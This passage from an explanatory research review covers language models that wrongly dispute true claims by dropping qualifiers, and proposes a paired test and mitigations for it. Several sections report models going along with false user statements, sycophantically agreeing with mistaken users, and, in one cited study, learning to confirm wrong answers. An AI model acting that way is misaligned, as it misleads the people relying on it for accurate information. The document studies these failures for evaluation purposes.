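Models also often leave real mistakes uncorrected. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (Chen, Lin et al., 2026) tested eight models on 300 false statements, first alone and then inside a routine request. The request supplied some background, specified the output and discouraged unrequested comments. The paper uses the term "correction suppression" for cases where a model corrects the statement in the first setting but goes along with it in the second.

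| Model | Corrected when alone | Corrected inside a request | Suppression rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96.3% | 10.0% | 89.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.7% | 15.0% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | 13.7% | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 92.0% | 17.3% | 81.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.3% | 50.7% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97.0% | 52.3% | 46.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 68.3% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 98.7% | 79.7% | 19.3% |

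The models plainly had the information needed to identify most of these statements as false. Chen, Lin and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-9B encoded the false words almost identically in both settings and assigned them about the same probability. The settings differed in how much attention the model gave those words early in its processing, when it was selecting the kind of reply to give.

These rates of uncorrected replies are probably higher than in everyday use, partly because a model told to leave out unsolicited comments is partly following instructions when it doesn't correct a statement. The researchers also tried up to ten requests for each statement and report that the median number needed to get an uncorrected reply was between one and four. They therefore seem to have counted a statement as suppressed if any attempt succeeded, in which case a single request would go uncorrected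 less often than the reported rates.

Rates of false correction measured on isolated claims could overstate how often people meet the error in chat. The experiment found a large gap between the two settings, and if a routine request makes models less likely to correct false statements, it may also make them less likely to dispute true statements that they misjudge. For example, a model that disputes the Kosciuszko claim when someone presents it alone might just write the packing list when the claim is an aside. This is a guess, because the experiment used only false statements.

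Models that object to a statement may not do so clearly. *Pushback in a Haystack* tested seven models on false statements in five languages and several kinds of prompt. One prompt asked directly whether a statement was true. In others, a student asked for search terms or a professor asked for papers on the topic. The models pushed back in 65.3% of their replies to the students and professors, and 29.4% of all these replies mixed pushback with praise or agreement. The models pushed back less on statements attributed to a textbook than on those attributed to a friend.

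These replies averaged about 47 lines, and the pushback took up only two or three of them. To see whether readers noticed, the researchers asked 300 people to rate the accuracy of false statements before and after reading a model's reply. English speakers rated the statement inaccurate 46.7% of the time after reading an explicit refutation and 28.7% of the time after reading only indirect pushback. German speakers responded similarly, but the only replies that reliably helped Chinese speakers began with agreement and then pushed back indirectly.

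The method also suits unwarranted corrections because it labels phrases instead of whole replies. A model could respond to a true claim about Kosciuszko by calling it correct in one line and "increasingly viewed as an oversimplification" in another. If the whole reply got a single label, a researcher would have to ignore one of the two. To fix the models' behavior, the team proposed starting each reply with "Wait a minute" and letting the model continue. This made models challenge more false statements, but part of the gain came with added false positives.

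Chatbots probably miss patients' real mistakes more often than they correct mistakes patients haven't made. In *What Patients Really Ask* (2026), Xiong, Jia and Wong report that a considerable share of the everyday medical questions they collected contained incorrect assumptions, and that models that scored well elsewhere struggled to identify them. Making a chatbot more agreeable to reduce unwarranted corrections would lead it to miss more of these assumptions.

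### Disputing what a person believes

One experiment in *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to the Kosciuszko error, because the right answer depends on a phrase that limits the claim. The paper introduced KaBLE, a set of 13,000 questions about facts, knowledge and belief. In this experiment, the user says "I believe that" followed by a statement, then asks, "Do I believe that?" The answer is always yes, even when the statement is false, such as "Sydney is the capital of Australia."

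Across 15 models, average accuracy was 92.1% when the belief was true and 54.4% when it was false. The wording was the same in both cases, and the truth of the belief has no bearing on whether the person holds it. The models seem to have judged the content of the belief, though the question was only whether the user held it.

A later version, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), tested 24 models and found the same pattern. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% on true beliefs to 64.4% on false ones, and DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90% to 14.4%. DeepSeek R1 is a reasoning model, so reasoning before answering doesn't guarantee that a model will distinguish whether someone holds a belief from whether the belief is true.

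We would expect this pattern if a model overlooked "I believe that", because it would assess only the statement that followed, answering "yes" if it was true and "no" if it was false. But the models did much better with false beliefs held by a third person, for which Suzgun and colleagues found an average accuracy of 80.7%. "James believes that" limits a statement in the same way as "I believe that", so a general failure to notice such phrases can't explain the whole difference. The models may have recognised the phrase and still contradicted a user who was repeating something false, perhaps because their developers had trained them not to endorse misinformation. The accuracy figures alone also don't show whether a model denied that the user held the belief or declined to say.

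It is odd to ask a model whether you hold a belief you have told it you hold. As with "it is believed that", people who say "I believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia" are usually asserting the claim, so a reply that names Canberra is helpful. The error is denying that the person holds the belief. A model can avoid this by acknowledging the belief and correcting the claim, for example "Yes, you've told me that you believe it, but the capital is Canberra."

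Some coverage got the result backwards. Scimex's *Large language models still struggle to tell fact from opinion* said that the models had "systematically failed to correct the false belief", but a model that ignored the question and corrected the belief would have got the answer wrong on this task.

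## Building a test that isolates dropped qualifiers

To test whether a model disputes true claims because it misses their qualifiers, a researcher needs claims whose correct verdict depends on the qualifier and similar claims whose verdict doesn't. Existing benchmarks supply parts of this, but none covered so far supplies all of it. The test proposed below combines methods developed for other purposes and has no results yet.

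### Four claims in each family

Each item is a family of four claims. A "true trap" is true as stated but would be false without its qualifier, and a "false trap" is false as stated but would be true without it. The other two are controls, one true and one false, whose truth doesn't depend on the qualifier.

| Claim | With the qualifier | Without it | Moons | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True trap | True | False | Titan is Saturn's largest moon | Iceland generates more electricity per person than China |
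| False trap | False | True | Ganymede is Saturn's largest moon | China generates more electricity per person than Iceland |
| True control | True | True | Ganymede is Jupiter's largest moon | The United States generates more electricity per person than India |
| False control | False | False | Rhea is Saturn's largest moon | India generates more electricity per person than the United States |

Without its qualifier, each moon claim is about the whole solar system and each electricity claim is about total output.

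For quantifiers, any "all" claim produces a family if its restrictor excludes the only exceptions. For example, "All primes greater than 2 are odd" is a true trap, and "Some primes greater than 2 are even" is a false trap. The controls are "Some primes greater than 2 are odd" and "All primes greater than 2 are even".

For "most", the false trap has to be a negative sentence, because reading "most" as "all" can't make a false affirmative sentence true. For example, "It isn't true that most mammals bear live young" is false, but it would be true with "all" in place of "most". Such a family also needs negative controls, in case the model just handles negation badly.

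The model labels each claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information" in a separate conversation, using a short passage that settles all four claims. For the moons, the passage would list several moons with their planets and diameters. It has to include Ganymede, because a larger moon can mislead the model only if the model has information about it. Supplying the facts also makes outdated training data an unlikely cause of errors.

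*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) is a precedent for testing a model on small variations of one item. Its measure, contrast consistency, gives a model credit only if it gets every item in a set right. A model that guessed at random between "supported" and "refuted" would pass a family of four items only one time in 16.

### The verdicts to expect

| Model | True trap | False trap | True control | False control |
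|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reader | Supported | Refuted | Supported | Refuted |
| Drops the qualifier | Refuted | Supported | Supported | Refuted |
| Always answers "false" | Refuted | Refuted | Refuted | Refuted |
| Always agrees | Supported | Supported | Supported | Supported |

A test with only true traps couldn't distinguish a model that drops qualifiers from one that always answers "false". The other three claims separate the two models.

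Real models will fall somewhere between these patterns. Suppose a model refutes 50% of the true traps, 20% of the true controls, 65% of the false traps and 95% of the false controls. It refutes true traps 30 percentage points more often than true controls, whose qualifiers don't matter, so dropped qualifiers shouldn't be blamed for the full 50%.

Even that understates how often the model drops qualifiers if it sometimes gives the same verdict regardless of the claim. The difference between the two controls shows how often its verdict depends on the claim at all, so dividing by that difference corrects for the problem:

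dropping rate = (true traps refuted − true controls refuted) ÷ (false controls refuted − true controls refuted)

In the example this is 30 ÷ 75, or 40%. The false traps provide a second estimate:

dropping rate = (false controls refuted − false traps refuted) ÷ (false controls refuted − true controls refuted)

This is also 30 ÷ 75. The two estimates should roughly agree if dropped qualifiers are the cause. If the model refutes too many true traps but handles the false traps well, the cause is probably something else, such as a tendency to object whenever the passage mentions a rival.

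The calculation assumes that the traps would be no harder than the controls for a model that read the qualifier. If the traps are confusing and the model guesses, it will refute about half of each kind and appear to drop many qualifiers. Its written replies can help show whether it was guessing.

### Scoring the written reply

For each objection, a scorer should check whether the reply restates the claim faithfully and whether its counterexample falls inside the restrictor. The table applies both checks to replies that wrongly dispute "Titan is Saturn's largest moon".

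| Claim as restated | Counterexample | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Titan is the largest moon | Ganymede | The model dropped the qualifier |
| Titan is Saturn's largest moon | Ganymede | The model repeated the qualifier but didn't apply it |
| Titan is Saturn's largest moon | Rhea | The model got a fact wrong |
| Titan is Saturn's largest moon | None | The reply doesn't show the cause |

A reply such as "Yes, though Jupiter's moon Ganymede is larger" is correct, because it uses Ganymede as context rather than as an objection.

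Pavlíček and colleagues' fact-checking model must match the subject, period and population before comparing figures, and "only incompatible quantities at matched scope refute." The same rule would suit the scorer, which could then label each counterexample "applicable", "not applicable" or "cannot determine". Wang and colleagues had models label passages this way, but the models often failed to recognise passages that didn't apply, so people would need to check the scorer's labels.

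Correct rejections need the same scrutiny. A model that rejects "Ganymede is Saturn's largest moon" by saying that Titan is the largest moon in the solar system reaches the right verdict for a wrong reason. Liu and colleagues call this a "lucky catch". In their self-checking experiment, only 19 of GPT-4o-mini's 75 correct rejections identified the actual mistake.

Some counterexamples fit the words of a claim but not its intended meaning. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) reviews AI counterexamples to mathematical conjectures and finds some so simple, such as a graph with a single point, that the model had probably misunderstood the conjecture's intended meaning. In some cases the model noted that its example refuted the conjecture "exactly as stated" and suggested amendments that would exclude it. These cases need a separate category because the restriction was never in the text. The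 main test should use only qualifiers stated in the claim.

A model's written explanation doesn't prove what caused its verdict. The strongest evidence would be a high dropping rate on both kinds of trap, together with replies that restate the broader claim and cite something outside the restrictor.

### Checking the labels

A model's correction of a claim counts as an error only if the claim was correctly labelled true. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), Seo, Han and colleagues tested how reliable such labels are, using 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking benchmarks. They ran four language models on the examples and looked for cases where a model's verdict differed from the label. A language model then ran three checks on the reasoning behind that verdict, for completeness, coherence and soundness. Two people examined each of the 344 examples that remained.

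They found that 117 labels were wrong (6.7% of all examples) and another 159 examples (9.1%) were ambiguous. The corrected, unambiguous examples became ClearFacts, and the ambiguous ones became GrayFacts. These rates don't describe the original benchmarks as a whole, because the team had already filtered out many unclear statements and hadn't inspected every remaining example.

The clean-up changed the ranking of the nine models, dropping MiniCheck-7B from second to fifth. Two of the strongest models agreed on 85.3% of ClearFacts but only 69.2% of GrayFacts.

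The number of claims labelled as supported rose from 872 to 897, even though the team was also removing ambiguous claims. Most of the wrong labels must therefore have marked supported claims as unsupported, which rewards a model for rejecting claims it should have accepted.

The method can also miss wrong labels, because people examined only examples on which at least one model disagreed with the label. If the person who wrote the label and all four models missed the same qualifier, nobody would have looked at the example. In a test of dropped qualifiers, people should therefore check every label.

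*LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (Tang and Qu, 2026) gives another reason not to leave this to models. It studies grammar tests in which a model should prefer the better of two nearly identical sentences. On an English set of 348 pairs, models asked to pick the better sentence agreed with the human majority about 94% to 95% of the time. But on the 19 pairs where people didn't support the intended answer, the models detected the problem only 9% to 20% of the time, compared with 47% for a single human judge. These detection rates are rough because there were so few such pairs.

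The models also flagged good items, and other models tended to score lower on these. Across the English set and a larger French one, ten small open-weight models scored 18.9 percentage points lower on pairs that people supported but the main filter flagged than on pairs the filter accepted. Removing everything the filter flagged raised the models' scores by 5.6 points, while removing the same number of pairs at random made no difference.

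The experiment was about grammar, but the same danger applies to factual claims. A model that misses "Saturn's" will report that "Titan is Saturn's largest moon" is mislabeled. If the researcher then deletes the item, the test loses the kind of claim it was meant to include.

Models can still do some of the preliminary checking. Chen and colleagues used one to check that the two versions of each sentence asserted the same facts, differed only in the intended limit and were equally formal. Two people could then independently judge each claim with and without its qualifier. Claims they still disagreed on after discussion would go into a separate set like GrayFacts. "The Murray is the longest river in Victoria" might end up there if one person counted rivers along the border and the other didn't.

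### Recording the date

Whether a claim is a trap can depend on when the model judges it. "Croatia was the newest member of the euro area in 2024" is now a true trap, but in 2025, before Bulgaria joined, it would have been a true control.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) introduces JSFactCheckBench, a dataset of 1,913 claims taken from language models' answers to 85 questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. Answers to 46% of the questions can change over time, so every label has a reference time. This is the day the team collected the evidence, unless the claim specifies another time.

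Telling models the reference time changed the scores of three of the six models by a statistically significant amount in at least one setting. The largest change for any model was 0.063 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers accepted evidence only from 1,397 approved web domains and excluded two fact-checking sites, whose articles might have revealed the verdict.

Three annotators judged each claim. Two others later relabelled a sample of 50, and all three sets of labels agreed on 94% of them. Checking each claim from scratch cost about $7.50.

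JSFactCheckBench also found that all four open-weight models did much worse when the claim appeared with the original question and full answer. LLM-jp-4 labelled 93% of claims "supported", up from 54%, although it was instructed to judge only the claim. The proposed test should therefore present claims by themselves first. It could then repeat them as asides in ordinary requests and report the two sets of results separately.

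### Asking more than once

A model may judge a claim correctly five times and get it wrong the sixth. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured this kind of inconsistency with 544 simple questions arranged in 136 families of four. Each family has an original question and three close variants, and each of the 18 models answered every question six times. If a model gets *c* of *n* attempts right, then:

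chance that *k* randomly chosen attempts are all right = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. A model that gets five of six attempts right has a single-try score of 83%, but the chance that four attempts are all right is 5 ÷ 15, or 33%. Multiplying this figure across the four questions gives the family score.

GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, was right on 97.8% of single tries and had a family score of 92.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2% and 63.0%. The gap between the two models was 6.6 percentage points on single tries and 29.4 points on families.

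One wording isn't enough to show whether a model can handle a kind of question. Among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on just one of the four questions. For the claim about moons, a researcher could change the word order ("Of Saturn's moons, Titan is the largest") or use another planet, since Titania is the largest moon of Uranus and Triton the largest of Neptune.

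Repeated attempts also distinguish a model that consistently misreads a true trap, refuting it six times out of six, from an unreliable one that refutes it three times. An average would combine these two problems. In Kelly and colleagues' results, each accounted for roughly half of the shortfall in family scores. The single-try rate is the right estimate of how often a user would get a false correction, because most people make a claim only once.

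About 8% of the wrong answers on the exam contain errors that resemble dropped qualifiers. In these, a model either solved the familiar version of a puzzle without noticing a changed detail or accepted a false premise. They make up less than 1% of all answers in the main comparison. The 8% figure combines both kinds of error and is approximate because a language model classified them.

Kelly and colleagues selected questions that at least one earlier model had failed. That helps find weaknesses, but it would exaggerate how common dropped qualifiers are. Whoever builds the proposed test should choose its families before running any model on them.

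### How many families are needed

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a difference between two models that answer the same questions. It applies equally well to one model's verdicts on two claims in each family:

number of families = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of the differences ÷ (difference to detect)²

The constants correspond to a 5% risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist and an 80% chance of detecting one that does.

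Suppose a model refutes the true trap but not the true control in 15% of families, and does the reverse in 5%. The difference is 10 percentage points. Each family scores 1, −1 or 0, so the variance is 0.15 + 0.05 − 0.10² = 0.19. The formula gives 7.85 × 0.19 ÷ 0.01, or about 150 families, which is 600 claims. At $7.50 a claim, labelling them would cost around $4,500, probably less because the claims in a family share their facts.

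If the traps and controls came from unrelated topics, detecting the same difference would require about 290 of each. Pairing reduces the number because some topics are harder than others, and comparing claims within a family removes much of that variation. Smaller differences require many more families, about 620 for a five-point difference with the same amount of disagreement.

Asking each question several times also makes it possible to detect smaller differences. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, moving from one answer per question to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Further repetition brings little improvement, because it can't remove the variation between questions.

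Results from repeated attempts at the same claim, or from rewordings of it, are not independent. Miller found that ignoring such groupings made the standard error on one reading test a third of what it should have been. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles paraphrases by resampling whole questions. The equivalent here would be to resample whole families, keeping each family's rewordings and repeated attempts together. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library for paired and grouped comparisons of this kind.

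*A Calibrated Instrument* also recommends checking the test on cases where the answer is known. One check is to run the same model twice, which should show no real difference. Another is to delete the qualifiers before giving the claims to a model that judges unqualified claims well. The estimated dropping rate should then be close to 100%. If it isn't, either the labels or the scoring must be wrong.

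### From test scores to real conversations

As with the cancer questions, a model that rarely rejects true claims can still be wrong most of the time when it rejects a claim, if most of the claims it is given are true.

For example, GPT-5.4 rejected 19.8% of the true clinical-trial claims and 94.1% of the ordinary false ones. The table shows what would happen with 1,000 claims if those rates held.

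| Share of claims that are true | True claims rejected | False claims rejected | Share of rejections that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99 | 471 | 17% |
| 79% | 156 | 198 | 44% |
| 90% | 178 | 94 | 65% |
| 99% | 196 | 9 | 95% |

The same model looks reliable on a benchmark where half the claims are true, but about two-thirds of its rejections would be wrong if 90% of users' claims were true. To reduce that to 10% of rejections, it would have to accept about 98.8% of true claims while still rejecting 94.1% of false ones.

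The 79% row uses the mix in JSFactCheckBench, where annotators found 929 claims supported and 250 refuted. Those claims came from language models, so the mix is only a rough guide to what people say in chat. Claims about clinical trials are also harder to check than most remarks in conversation, and "rejected" in that experiment included claims that the evidence merely failed to support. The percentages therefore don't estimate how often GPT-5.4 wrongly corrects its users.

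The dropping rate needs a similar conversion, since half the claims in the proposed test are traps and most ordinary claims aren't. If one claim in 50 were a true trap and a model dropped the qualifier in 10% of them, it would misjudge two claims in every 1,000 for this reason. It would correct the user less often, because models don't comment on many claims. Researchers would have to count the true traps in a sample of actual conversations to find the real figure.

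## Reducing false corrections and checking the cost

Developers can try to reduce dropped qualifiers by changing the model's training, what happens before, during or after it reaches a verdict, or the wording of its reply. Each change can make another error more common, and researchers have tested almost none of them on dropped qualifiers.

| Where it acts | Change | What it may make worse | Tested on dropped qualifiers? |
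|---|---|---|---|
| Before the verdict | Restate the claim with every qualifier | Verdicts on a faulty restatement | No |
| Before the verdict | Ask the user what they meant | Needless questions | No |
| At the verdict | Read "all" strictly and "usually" by the main trend | Rejection of loosely worded true claims | Not separately |
| After the verdict | Withdraw verdicts that fail a check | Loss of correct verdicts | No |
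| After the verdict | Take a vote or audit quotations | Cost, and confidence in shared mistakes | No |
| Training | Balance users who are right and wrong | Blanket agreement or disagreement, if the balance is off | No |
| Training | Add claims with altered numbers | Misreading of number phrases missing from the training | Partly, for "about" and "more than" |
| Reply | Give the verdict first and context separately | Longer, fussier answers | No |

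### Restating the claim or asking about it

The easiest change is to have the model write out the claim, with its comparison class, denominator and dates, before it looks for evidence. For the Kosciuszko claim, it would then search for mainland mountains above 2,228 metres, and Mawson Peak wouldn't come up. But the restatement can lose the qualifier too, and paraphrasing helped ChatGPT but hurt GPT-4 in Song and colleagues' experiment, which is a reason to expect mixed results. A program could confirm that each limiting phrase in the user's sentence reappears in the restatement. That would catch a lost phrase but not a model that copies "on the mainland" and then ignores it, so checking the whole claim again would still be useful.

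Asking the user is better suited to unstated restrictions. *Decide less, communicate more* (2025) proposes this for medical fact-checking, modelled on a doctor's consultation, but does not report a trial. A patient who says that a drug "works" might mean that it relieves symptoms or that it prolongs life. The proposed system would generate a tree of clarifying questions, check each reading of the claim and include all of them in its answer.

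The trials of clarifying questions have used ambiguous questions, not claims. One of the prompts in *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) tells a model to ask only if at least two plausible readings lead to different answers that it can reliably give. The same test would work for claims. If "everyone passed" could mean one class or the whole year group, and everyone in the year group passed, the claim is true on both readings and the model doesn't need to ask which was meant.

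A prompt in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) instead encourages the model to answer early, because the user will correct an answer that misses the point. That saves time when someone wants information, but in fact-checking the early answer could itself be the false correction.

Neither approach helps with the Kosciuszko claim, because the user has already said "on the mainland". Asking what the user meant would only help a model that missed the phrase, but that model interprets the claim in only one way and so has no reason to ask.

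### Different rules for different qualifiers

Liu and colleagues found that general instructions to be stricter or more lenient mostly reduce one kind of error while increasing the other. The system in *SciLens* instead varies its strictness by word. It tests words such as "all" and "highest" strictly, judges "usually", "slightly" and "similar" by the main trend in a table or chart, without a fixed threshold, and accepts "around" if the direction and rough size are right.

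Under this policy, a platypus wouldn't refute "Mammals usually bear live young", which is an improvement on treating every exception as a refutation. But the policy still doesn't help with Mawson Peak, and it could add errors by refuting an "all" that the speaker meant loosely or accepting a "usually" that the figures barely support.

The system did better than direct prompting on 747 combinations of a scientific claim and a table or chart. With the larger of two Qwen models, macro-F1 rose from 76.0 to 79.2 out of 100. Many claims appear twice, once with evidence that supports them and once with altered evidence that refutes them. The share of these pairs with both versions judged correctly rose from 54.8% to 63.1%, and most of that gain came from charts.

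These results are for the whole system, which also splits each claim and matches its parts to particular cells, lines or legends. The altered evidence included swapped legends and edited cells, so better matching could explain the whole gain. No comparison removes only the qualifier policy. Both measures also combine wrong rejections with wrong acceptances.

The system answers "Refuted" when evidence is missing or unclear, which could create false corrections, and the task offers no third label. For tables, a later check can reverse a refutation that isn't based on an explicit contradiction. For charts, an unreadable legend leads to "Refuted" unless something else in the image confirms the claim. In a chat, that would mean telling someone they are wrong because the legend can't be read. A developer who borrows the qualifier policy should add a "not enough information" verdict and follow the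 rule that a lack of evidence doesn't refute a claim.

### Checks that withdraw a verdict

A program can also inspect a model's verdict and withdraw it if the reply doesn't back it up. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček and colleagues measured what four rules of this kind did to the verdicts of a nine-billion-parameter (9B) Qwen model:

- A "supported" or "refuted" verdict needs at least one passage that the model itself marked as pointing the same way.
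- A "supported" verdict needs the model to report that the evidence covers the claim.
- A verdict of conflicting evidence needs passages on both sides, and passages on both sides need that verdict.
- If the claim contains a reporting word such as "said" or "declared", a second call to the model checks whether the passages establish who said what and when.

A verdict that fails the rules becomes "not enough information". On 100 AVeriTeC claims, the rules cut the number of correct verdicts from 71 to 65, while always answering "refuted" would have got 66 right. On 193 claims from FEVER and its adversarial sequel, the number rose from 149 to 150. The team had used all these claims while developing the system, so the results may not carry over to new ones.

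The rule about reporting words caused most of the harm. It withdrew ten verdicts, seven of them correct. The program used a list of words to trigger the check, and it treated "states" in "35% of revenue goes to states" as a verb of reporting. A check for dropped qualifiers could easily make the same mistake. If "most" triggered it, it would run on "the most recent election" as well as "Most mammals bear live young".

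None of the rules can turn a verdict into "refuted", so they can't cause a false correction. They can remove one by changing the verdict to "not enough information", but this doesn't improve ordinary accuracy, because that label is also wrong for a true claim. Across all three datasets, the rules withdrew 24 verdicts. Ten had been correct, and five should have been "not enough information". Of the other nine, five were wrong "supported" verdicts on false claims and two were declarations of conflict. That leaves at most two false corrections, too few to justify withdrawing ten correct verdicts.

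The program should have corrected some of the verdicts it withdrew. For the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions, the model reasoned that the evidence refuted the claim but entered "supported", which the program replaced with "not enough information". Across ten models that judged the same evidence, 27 withdrawn verdicts were contradicted by every confidently marked passage. Taking the verdict from the passages would have given the correct label in 19 of these cases, but it would also have produced some new errors.

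The net effect of the rules also depends on the model. Across the ten models tested, it ranged from four correct verdicts gained to 15 lost, so a developer who switches models has to measure it again.

### Larger models, votes and audited quotations

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* compares three ways of using more computation to check a claim. Pavlíček and colleagues took 300 AVeriTeC claims and gave every procedure the same evidence, which mixed the annotators' findings with passages written for other claims. The audit procedure collects quotations for and against the claim, and a model judges each one without being shown which side proposed it.

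| Procedure | Correct, of 300 | Supported claims accepted, of 105 | Refuted claims rejected, of 105 | Tokens per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 9B model | 186 | 72 | 74 | 3,754 |
| One 27B model | 156 | 44 | 73 | 3,824 |
| Vote of five by the 9B model | 196 | 74 | 83 | 18,678 |
| Audited quotations, 9B model | 164 | 69 | 61 | 17,244 |

The 27B model refuted at most two of the 105 supported claims, even though it looks worst. It accepted 44 and answered "not enough information" on 59. That is an excellent record for a developer who mainly worries about false corrections. The 9B model failed to accept 33, and the totals don't show how many of those it refuted.

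One of the claims names two men jailed for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence describes the attack and the prison sentences but doesn't include the men's names. The 9B model accepted the claim, as the annotators had, while the 27B model declined because the names were missing. Requiring evidence for every detail is roughly the opposite of dropping a qualifier. The prompt asked for evidence of the whole claim, and the team had developed it with the 9B model, so a different prompt might have narrowed the gap between the two models.

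Voting helps when a model makes a mistake only occasionally. If each of five readings independently goes wrong with probability *p*, and all the wrong readings agree, then:

chance that the majority is wrong = 10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

If a model misreads a qualifier 20% of the time, a majority vote over repeated answers would reduce the error rate to about 6%. If it misreads the qualifier 80% of the time, the vote would be wrong about 94% of the time. The results suggest that many errors are of the second kind, which voting doesn't fix. The single 9B model and the vote both got 94 claims wrong, and they gave the same wrong verdict on 81 of them. Using a model from another company might not help much either. The 27B Qwen model and Google's Gemma 4 gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of the 124 claims that both misjudged.

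The audit works better as a second opinion than by itself. Using its verdict wherever it produced one, and the 9B model's verdict otherwise, raised the number of correct verdicts from 186 to 195, though it also overturned seven correct ones. Voting gave almost the same total and took a similar amount of compute. Both gains are small, given that reordering the passages alone changed whether the verdict was right on 8% of the claims.

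A quotation can pass an audit without concerning the claim. In one test, researchers removed the relevant evidence and left only passages about other claims. For "Being vegan for a year saves 365 animals", the procedure found a passage about a prank website called React 365 and returned "refuted". The quotation was genuine, but it was about an unrelated news story. A model can make much the same mistake with Mawson Peak. A 27B auditor rejected the React 365 quotation.

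A rule meant to prevent such mismatches caused a different problem by requiring the claim to state the period of any numerical comparison. Someone claimed that tourism makes up 24% of Kenya's GDP, and the evidence gave 8.2%, 10% and 10.9%. The auditor assigned these figures to 2017–2020, but the claim gave no dates, so the program blocked the refutation. Rules like this blocked some findings even though the proposer and the auditor agreed about what the quotation showed. These blocked findings made up between 6% and 15% of all proposed findings, depending on the version of the audit. The program should still match scope to catch dropped qualifiers, but it needs to distinguish dates the claim excludes from dates it doesn't mention.

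### Training on users who are right as well as wrong

Developers often train models on preference data, pairs of replies in which one is marked as better. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines three such datasets and finds no general preference for agreeing with users. But it warns that a dataset full of valid claims can rightly reward agreement and still teach a model to agree when a claim is wrong. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a simple case of this, in which a model was trained to confirm users' answers to arithmetic problems. The answers in training were always right, but the model later confirmed wrong ones too.

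Training only on mistaken users carries the opposite risk. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, avoided both risks by using each trivia question twice, once with a user who believes a wrong answer and once with a user who believes the right one. The better reply corrects the first user and agrees with the second. After training on 1,000 pairs, sycophantic agreement fell from 28% to 2% in a small Mistral model and from 52% to 28% in a small Gemma model.

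Those rates count only agreement with users who were wrong, so they can't show whether the models still agreed with users who were right, which was the purpose of the balancing. The results from Beigi and colleagues and from Ma and colleagues are a reason to measure both kinds of agreement. Ma and colleagues also found that resisting pressure and accepting good evidence relied on overlapping components inside their models. Their attempt to adjust the two separately brought only modest gains.

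Balanced data may do little to stop models from missing qualifiers. When Pandey switched off a small set of components in the Gemma model, sycophancy rose from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on factual statements barely changed. Deciding whether to defer to a user therefore seems partly separate from deciding whether a statement is true. A model could learn when to defer and still miss a qualifier, such as "Saturn's" in a claim about moons.

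The data would have to include claims that are true or false depending on the qualifier. The better reply would agree that Titan is Saturn's largest moon and disagree that Ganymede is Saturn's largest moon. Ordinary trivia rarely requires this distinction, even when well balanced.

### Training on altered numbers

The best evidence on training comes from work on numerical claims, which includes two real qualifiers, "about" and "more than". In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, Aarnes and Setty (2026) trained small Qwen3 models on real claims and on copies edited as in their earlier experiment. The edits left some copies true and made others false. The table gives the 8B model's percentages of correct verdicts.

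| Training data | True claims, unedited | True claims with "about" | True claims with a range | True claims edited to be false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86 | 81 | 85 | 63 |
| Unedited claims only | 96 | 96 | 95 | 9 |
| All six kinds of edit | 93 | 89 | 93 | 98 |
| All except "about" | 92 | 54 | 93 | 99 |
| All except ranges | 96 | 96 | 66 | 96 |
| Random numbers only | 95 | 58 | 18 | 81 |

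Training on unedited claims made the model accept almost anything that resembled a true claim. Training on all the edits fixed that and made the model better at accepting true claims than it was before training. This is an exception to the usual trade-off between accepting false claims and disputing true ones.

The benefit depended heavily on the training mix. The model that never saw "about" in training rejected 46% of the true claims that contained it, and the one trained only on random replacements rejected 82% of the true claims with ranges. The training produced these false corrections. The models may have ignored the qualifier and compared the bare numbers, or learned to treat any unfamiliar number format as a sign of tampering. Testing only on false claims would have missed the problem, since the model trained without "about" got 99% of those right.

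The model trained on all six kinds of edit made a different kind of error with "more than". Aarnes and Setty also used VitaminC, a dataset that pairs each claim with two versions of a Wikipedia sentence. They selected pairs in which the versions differ by a number and one supports the claim while the other refutes it. The model classified "$24.9 million" as support for "grossed more than $25 million". It seems to have ignored "more than" and checked whether the two figures were roughly equal.

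This model wrongly confirmed the claim in 31.5% of pairs and wrongly refuted it in 15.0%, compared with 8.4% and 8.8% for the untrained model. Ignoring "more than" could explain both increases, because a film that made $40 million supports the claim but would fail a test of rough equality. A prompt that described the mistake recovered only about half of the lost accuracy. Training on both datasets worked much better, with about 98% accuracy on each.

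The researchers also report that the trained model scored 98% on true claims edited to be false, compared with 74% for GPT-5.4 Pro. Much of that gap comes from claims in which hash marks replaced the number. The dataset labels these false, but "not enough information" would be a more natural verdict. On the four kinds of edit that substituted a different number, GPT-5.4 Pro scored between 86% and 93%.

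Nobody has shown that a similar mix works for comparison classes or denominators. The numerical results suggest that a developer would need true and false examples of each type of qualifier, because a model can learn to handle "about" and still mishandle "more than".

### Wording the reply

A chatbot can also repeat the qualifier in its verdict and put any context in a separate sentence: "Yes, it's the highest mountain on the Australian mainland. Mawson Peak, on Heard Island, is higher."

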